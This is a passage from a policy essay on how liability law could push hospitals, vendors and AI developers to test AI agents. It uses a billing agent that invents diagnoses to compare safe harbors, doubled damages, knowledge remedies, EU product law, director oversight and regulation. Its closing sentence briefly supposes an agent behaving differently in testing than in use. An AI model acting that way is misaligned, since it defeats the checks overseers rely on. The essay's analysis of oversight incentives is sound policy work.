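Keeping test results out of court deprives victims of evidence. In the example, if a hospital asks and fixes the fault without the protection, $40,000 of expected harm remains, and victims expect to recover $72,000 because the records help them win double damages. With the protection, they expect to recover only $12,000. If the hospital would have asked anyway, victims lose $60,000 in expected recovery and get nothing in return.

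But many of these records would not exist without the protection. If the hospital never asks, victims suffer $200,000 of expected harm and recover $60,000, a net loss of $140,000. If the protection persuades the hospital to ask and fix the fault, they suffer $40,000 of expected harm and recover $12,000, which cuts their net loss by $112,000 to $28,000.

Victims as a group are therefore better off if more than about 35% of the protected hospitals (60 ÷ 172) asked *because of* the protection. That share is easier to reach when fixes are cheap. It is hard to reach when they are expensive, since the protection alone doesn't persuade a purely self-interested hospital to pay $300,000. I know of no good estimate of the share for AI, but the EPA's experience suggests that it would depend heavily on how likely firms think they are to get caught.

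Lawmakers can reduce the loss to victims by protecting the analysis but not the underlying facts. Under the patient safety law, a patient can still obtain the doctor's notes and the bill. An AI safe harbor could likewise let victims obtain the agent's logs. But companies may try to claim such a privilege too broadly. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a hospital tried to withhold incident reports from the family of a brain-injured patient because the reports were in its patient safety system. Florida's supreme court ruled that the privilege did not cover reports that state law required the hospital to make.

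A safe harbor can also reduce penalties without letting a firm keep money it should not have. The EPA can still take back what a company saved by breaking the law. A hospital that discovered false diagnoses could likewise avoid extra damages but still have to repay Medicare in full.

### When compliance becomes paperwork

If a safe harbor accepts any test, firms will have a reason to choose a bad one. Suppose the law gave the hospital complete immunity for having a test report on file. A $1,000 test that never finds anything would then be the hospital's only expense, while a real test and the occasional fix would cost $80,000. The expected harm would still be $200,000, and victims would recover none of it. This is worse than having no safe harbor, because without one, victims of a hospital that never tested can sometimes win in court.

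Kierans and colleagues favor more documentation, though they worry that AI companies could comply only on paper. They cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure to liability. They also suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers' practices, with a cap on liability as the incentive. The model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what American nuclear operators pay after an accident. Such a cap would also leave developers with less to lose from the largest accidents, so the certifier's checks would have to be good.

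Good checks may be hard to get at first. While opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards. They had an interest in avoiding audits, but their objection is serious for any safe harbor that relies on certificates.

For the billing agent, the law could avoid much of this problem by requiring an independent coder to check a sample of claims, and then a second sample after the fix to show that it worked. This test would be hard to pass with paperwork alone, though it would not detect every kind of misaligned behavior.

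Protecting only the hospital would also give the software vendor no reason to answer the hospital's questions, since the answers would still be evidence against the vendor. The law could also protect any supplier that answers, if it corrects the fault for all its customers. Without that condition, the vendor could fix the agent for the one contractor whose client asked and leave the faulty version running at the other 49.

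## Would penalties for failing to investigate work better?

A penalty raises the cost of not asking, rather than lowering the cost of asking as a safe harbor does. Suppose a legislature tells courts to double the damages whenever a hospital group loses a lawsuit over an AI agent that it never asked about. Not asking would then cost the group $120,000 on average instead of $60,000. Asking would still cost $152,000, so the group wouldn't ask.

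The conditional safe harbor, which protects a hospital only if it fixes the faults it finds, lowers the cost of asking to $92,000. That isn't enough alone either, but it is enough with the penalty.

| Rule | Cost of not asking | Cost of asking and fixing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | $60,000 | $152,000 | Not asking |
| Double damages for not asking | $120,000 | $152,000 | Not asking |
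| Conditional safe harbor | $60,000 | $92,000 | Not asking |
| Both measures | $120,000 | $92,000 | Asking |

This result depends heavily on how often victims win without the hospital's records, which the example sets at 30%. With the safe harbor, asking costs $80,000 plus the win rate × $40,000. Not asking costs the win rate × $200,000, times whatever multiple of ordinary damages the court awards. Asking is therefore cheaper when

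multiple > 0.2 + 0.4 ÷ win rate

The penalty has to be largest where ignorance protects the hospital best. If victims win 30% of the time, damages have to be only a little over one and a half times the usual amount. At 10% they have to be more than 4.2 times the usual amount, and at 5% more than 8.2 times. Doubling damages works only if victims win more than about 22% of the time.

The penalty would work without the safe harbor if juries did not double the damages against hospitals that ask and pay for a fix. Asking would then cost $116,000, or $4,000 less than not asking. With both the penalty and the safe harbor, the hospital would ask as long as the fix cost less than $440,000.

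### Extra damages and personal liability

Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties of this kind for legislatures to consider. They are aimed at AI developers, not at buyers like the hospital.

| What the developer failed to do | When the penalty applies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Discover and disclose the harmful incident, or take reasonable measures to do so | After a victim wins a lawsuit | Extra damages, for the victim or the government |
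| Employ competent, independent outsiders to investigate such risks periodically | After a victim wins a lawsuit | Extra damages, for the victim or the government |
| Employ such outsiders | After certain catastrophes | Officers and directors must personally compensate victims |
| Use a specific precaution that a comparable developer used | After a catastrophe that the precaution might have prevented | Penalties or extra damages, which officers and directors may have to pay themselves |

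If a developer pays an extra penalty whenever it fails to discover an incident, it pays even after a careful search that found nothing. Limiting the penalty to developers that did not take reasonable measures avoids this, but a court then has to decide what measures would have been reasonable.

A court can much more easily check whether a developer employed outside evaluators, but the developer could choose ones who are unlikely to embarrass it. In discussing expert witnesses, Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and staff many of the organizations that test dangerous models. Some of them probably still hold shares in those companies, and the organizations depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation for access. The "credibly independent" standard in his proposals may therefore be hard to meet.

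Personal liability for directors is meant for disasters that would bankrupt the company. The directors couldn't pay for a catastrophe either, but the prospect of losing their savings might make them order an investigation. The threat would be much weaker if companies or insurers could cover the directors' losses, so a legislature would have to prohibit that.

All these penalties share the weakness of doubled damages, which is that somebody has to notice the harm and link it to the model.

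### Making a company do the research

Wendy Wagner, who studied untested chemicals in the 1990s, has since proposed making deliberate ignorance a basis for legal claims. In *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), she argues that victims need legal tools to make large companies disclose what they know about widespread harms and rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know.

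Her proposal builds on *The Knowledge Remedy*, a 2020 article by the law professor Alexandra Lahav. Under a knowledge remedy, a court orders the manufacturer to do the research that victims can't afford, rather than pay compensation. If the research finds a danger, victims can use it to sue for their injuries.

Something similar happened in the litigation over C8, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. In a settlement with people whose drinking water contained C8, DuPont agreed to pay for an independent panel of epidemiologists. About 69,000 people took part in the health project that supplied much of the panel's data. By 2012 the panel had found probable links to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 injury claims. DuPont agreed to the research without being ordered to,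 but the case shows why a company might resist such an order.

The remedy would be much cheaper to apply to the billing agent. A patient who found one invented diagnosis could ask a judge to make the contractor pay an independent coder to compare a sample of claims with the doctors' notes. The comparison would take weeks rather than years, but the patient would have to find the invented diagnosis first. In an earlier essay on the law professor Marshall Shapo's work, Wagner acknowledged that a knowledge remedy would probably be limited to hazards that already appear to be hurting people.

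In the same essay, Wagner was wary of the simpler change of letting victims win with weaker proof of causation when a company did not test. Some courts have tried this, but she thought their attempts risked too many mistaken verdicts and opportunistic lawsuits. Ordering research avoids that problem because the company doesn't pay for injuries until there is evidence that it caused them.

### Europe's new product law

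The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

The directive also makes it riskier to withhold evidence. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

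This presumption penalizes a company for hiding test results, but not for having none. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the company's disposal and does not require new tests, so a software vendor that never tested its agent could avoid the presumption by handing over the few records it has.

Other parts of the directive give less protection to such a vendor. A court can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or when a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can argue in its defense that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, unless national law excludes that defense. But the defense depends on the most advanced scientific knowledge available, not on what the manufacturer knew.

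If the hospital were in Europe and an invented diagnosis led a doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug, the patient could sue the vendor without proving carelessness. The directive would do little about the false bills. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for lost money. The directive also wouldn't usually make the hospital group liable, because the group only buys a service that uses the software. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order both users and makers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. The European Commission withdrew it, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

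Each of the 27 member states has to write the Product Liability Directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. In June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that month that many states were making no progress and that national differences were already appearing. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that Germany's new rules take effect on time and cover apps, software and AI systems. It is unclear how many other countries will meet the deadline. If a country is late, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

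Even in countries that adopt the directive on time, it will be years before anyone knows how courts apply the presumptions. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), the rules do not cover products already on the market, and countries will probably differ on procedure.

### What directors have to monitor

American corporate law already has a penalty for directors who deliberately avoid learning about problems at their company. It comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors for patient referrals. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. While approving a settlement, the judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them.

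Corporate directors break their duty of oversight if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. A poor system set up in good faith usually protects them, because shareholders have to prove bad faith. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of a successful complaint. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had to recall all its products after a listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report on food safety, and no regular discussion of it in its minutes. Delaware's supreme court allowed the case to continue because food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream.

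The gaps in the minutes helped the shareholders. This reverses the usual incentive to avoid keeping records, since a company without them is normally harder to sue. Gaps in the minutes could similarly hurt a hospital board that never discussed whether its Medicare claims were accurate.

But courts dismiss most *Caremark* claims early, and hardly any have ended in a judgment against directors after a trial. Even when a claim survives dismissal, the directors may not pay. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a Delaware judge let shareholders sue the board, and insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. The money in such cases goes to the company, not to the people it harmed. And many American hospitals are nonprofits, which have no shareholders to sue.

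Petrin finds that courts have given directors almost no specific guidance on AI and suggests that rulings on companies' liability to outsiders could help define what boards must do. For now, a hospital board that receives an annual report on billing has probably met its duty, even if the report never mentions AI, so the duty is less useful against boards that receive very little information than against those that receive none.

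### How much inquiry is enough?

A penalty for not asking, like a safe harbor that accepts any test, gives the hospital a reason to ask as cheaply as possible. Suppose the hospital sends its contractor a standard $1,000 questionnaire, gets reassuring answers and files them. If courts accept this as asking, the hospital avoids doubled damages and expects to pay $61,000 in total. A real inquiry costs $92,000 even with the safe harbor, so the hospital will send the questionnaire.

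Now suppose courts sometimes recognize that a questionnaire is inadequate and reject it. The hospital then expects to pay $121,000. But courts can also wrongly reject a real inquiry, and the hospital then loses its safe harbor and expects to pay $152,000. A real inquiry is cheaper on average only if courts reject questionnaires at least 52 percentage points more often than they reject real inquiries.

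If courts reject 80% of questionnaires and 20% of real inquiries, the questionnaire costs $109,000 on average and the real inquiry $104,000. If they reject only 60% of questionnaires, the questionnaire costs $97,000 and is cheaper again. Judges who know little about AI may find it difficult to tell the two apart that reliably. A legislature could help by defining the inquiry precisely, but such a definition would miss faults that nobody had thought of.

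Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, describe how cyber insurers use questionnaires that ask companies dozens of questions about security, without checking how the companies carry it out. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Because insurers can't measure security well, most base their prices on a company's revenue and industry. Companies then have little financial reason to improve their security.

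If insurers treat AI the same way, insurance could cancel the penalty. A hospital whose premium depends only on its size and industry pays the same premium whether or not it investigates, and the insurer pays any doubled damages. Some states forbid insurance for punitive damages, and a legislature could also forbid it for these doubled damages. Insurers may also do better than Schwarcz and Wolff expect, since Tech Policy Press credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. The two accounts are compatible, because insurers can spread a simple safeguard without being able to tell who uses it properly.

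### Firms that can't pay, and firms that shouldn't have to ask

Increasing damages stops adding deterrence much sooner for a small contractor than for an AI developer. Suppose the billing contractor is liable instead of the hospital, and has $1 million. The agent has a 2% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and victims then have a 30% chance of winning. The contractor can lose only $1 million, so it expects to pay $6,000 if it doesn't ask, even if the penalty is double or ten times the damages.

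Ramakrishnan also worries about what a company does between causing a disaster and losing the lawsuit. If it expects to go bankrupt anyway, it may gamble on something profitable but dangerous. For an AI developer, that could mean racing to build a more powerful model.

Insurance would help victims of such companies, but it may be getting harder to buy. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from company policies. Without insurance, a large hospital pays the full penalty itself, but a small contractor's victims may get almost nothing.

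For small buyers, by contrast, an inquiry can cost more than it is worth. Suppose a clinic faces the same chances as the hospital group, but its bills could do at most $500,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, half the price of asking. If victims win 30% of the time, doubled damages cost the clinic only $6,000 on average, so it would sensibly not ask and accept the risk of the penalty. A penalty large enough to make it ask would waste money, since asking costs more than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

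Putting the main duty on the vendor would be cheaper, because the vendor could test the agent once for all its customers. Buyers would still have to check how the agent behaves on their own records, but a small clinic could reasonably do less checking than a hospital group.

### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

Ramakrishnan doubts that even these penalties would be enough, so he also wants outsiders to have the legal power to check that developers investigate their risks. In a 2024 newspaper article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed regulation might be premature. He believed then that dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, and he changed his mind because they are now emerging.

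Schwarcz and Wolff reach a similar conclusion from the history of cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the cyber insurance market, hoping insurers would collect data on attacks and reward good security. The market grew, but companies kept most incidents secret and insurers never reliably learned which safeguards worked. In 2022 Congress finally passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require reports, audits and tests for AI now rather than wait for insurers again.

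In the hospital example, the main advantage of such a rule is that it doesn't need a victim who wins in court. Even if victims never won, asking would cost the hospital only $80,000 more than not asking. Multiplying damages wouldn't close that gap, because the hospital would never have to pay any. A regulator that checked every hospital could make asking worthwhile with a fine just above $80,000. If it checked one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $800,000, which is large but possible.

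The main argument against regulation is that regulators may not know what to require. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards. Liability doesn't require anyone to list the dangers in advance, because a company pays for whatever harm it causes. It also compensates victims, which an inspection does not. An essay for the Institute for Law & AI argues that liability should be the centerpiece of AI governance because most of the risk falls on people who have no say in it. But it accepts that liability is poorly suited to funding safety research that benefits everyone.

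Regulation can reward ignorance too. Wagner points out that American companies introducing a new chemical have to submit only the hazard information they already have. If regulators want tests, they must order them, and manufacturers can fight the orders in court. By 2009, regulators had banned only five chemicals under the main law, which dates from 1976. Wagner still considers better regulation the highest priority, but would make manufacturers assess the risks themselves before selling a chemical. She would keep tort law to catch what regulators miss, and suggests that companies may need several years of amnesty while they start looking. Her proposal resembles the combination that works in the hospital example, a duty to look and protection for what is found.

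A rule for billing agents would also have to require enough checking to catch rare errors. If an agent invents one diagnosis in every 20,000 claims, a hospital that checks 200 claims has about a 1% chance of finding one. The hospital could comply with the rule every year and still miss the problem. The vendor could run the agent on 60,000 synthetic sets of notes with known answers and compare the results automatically. This would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one invented diagnosis, provided that the agent behaves the same way in testing as it does in use.
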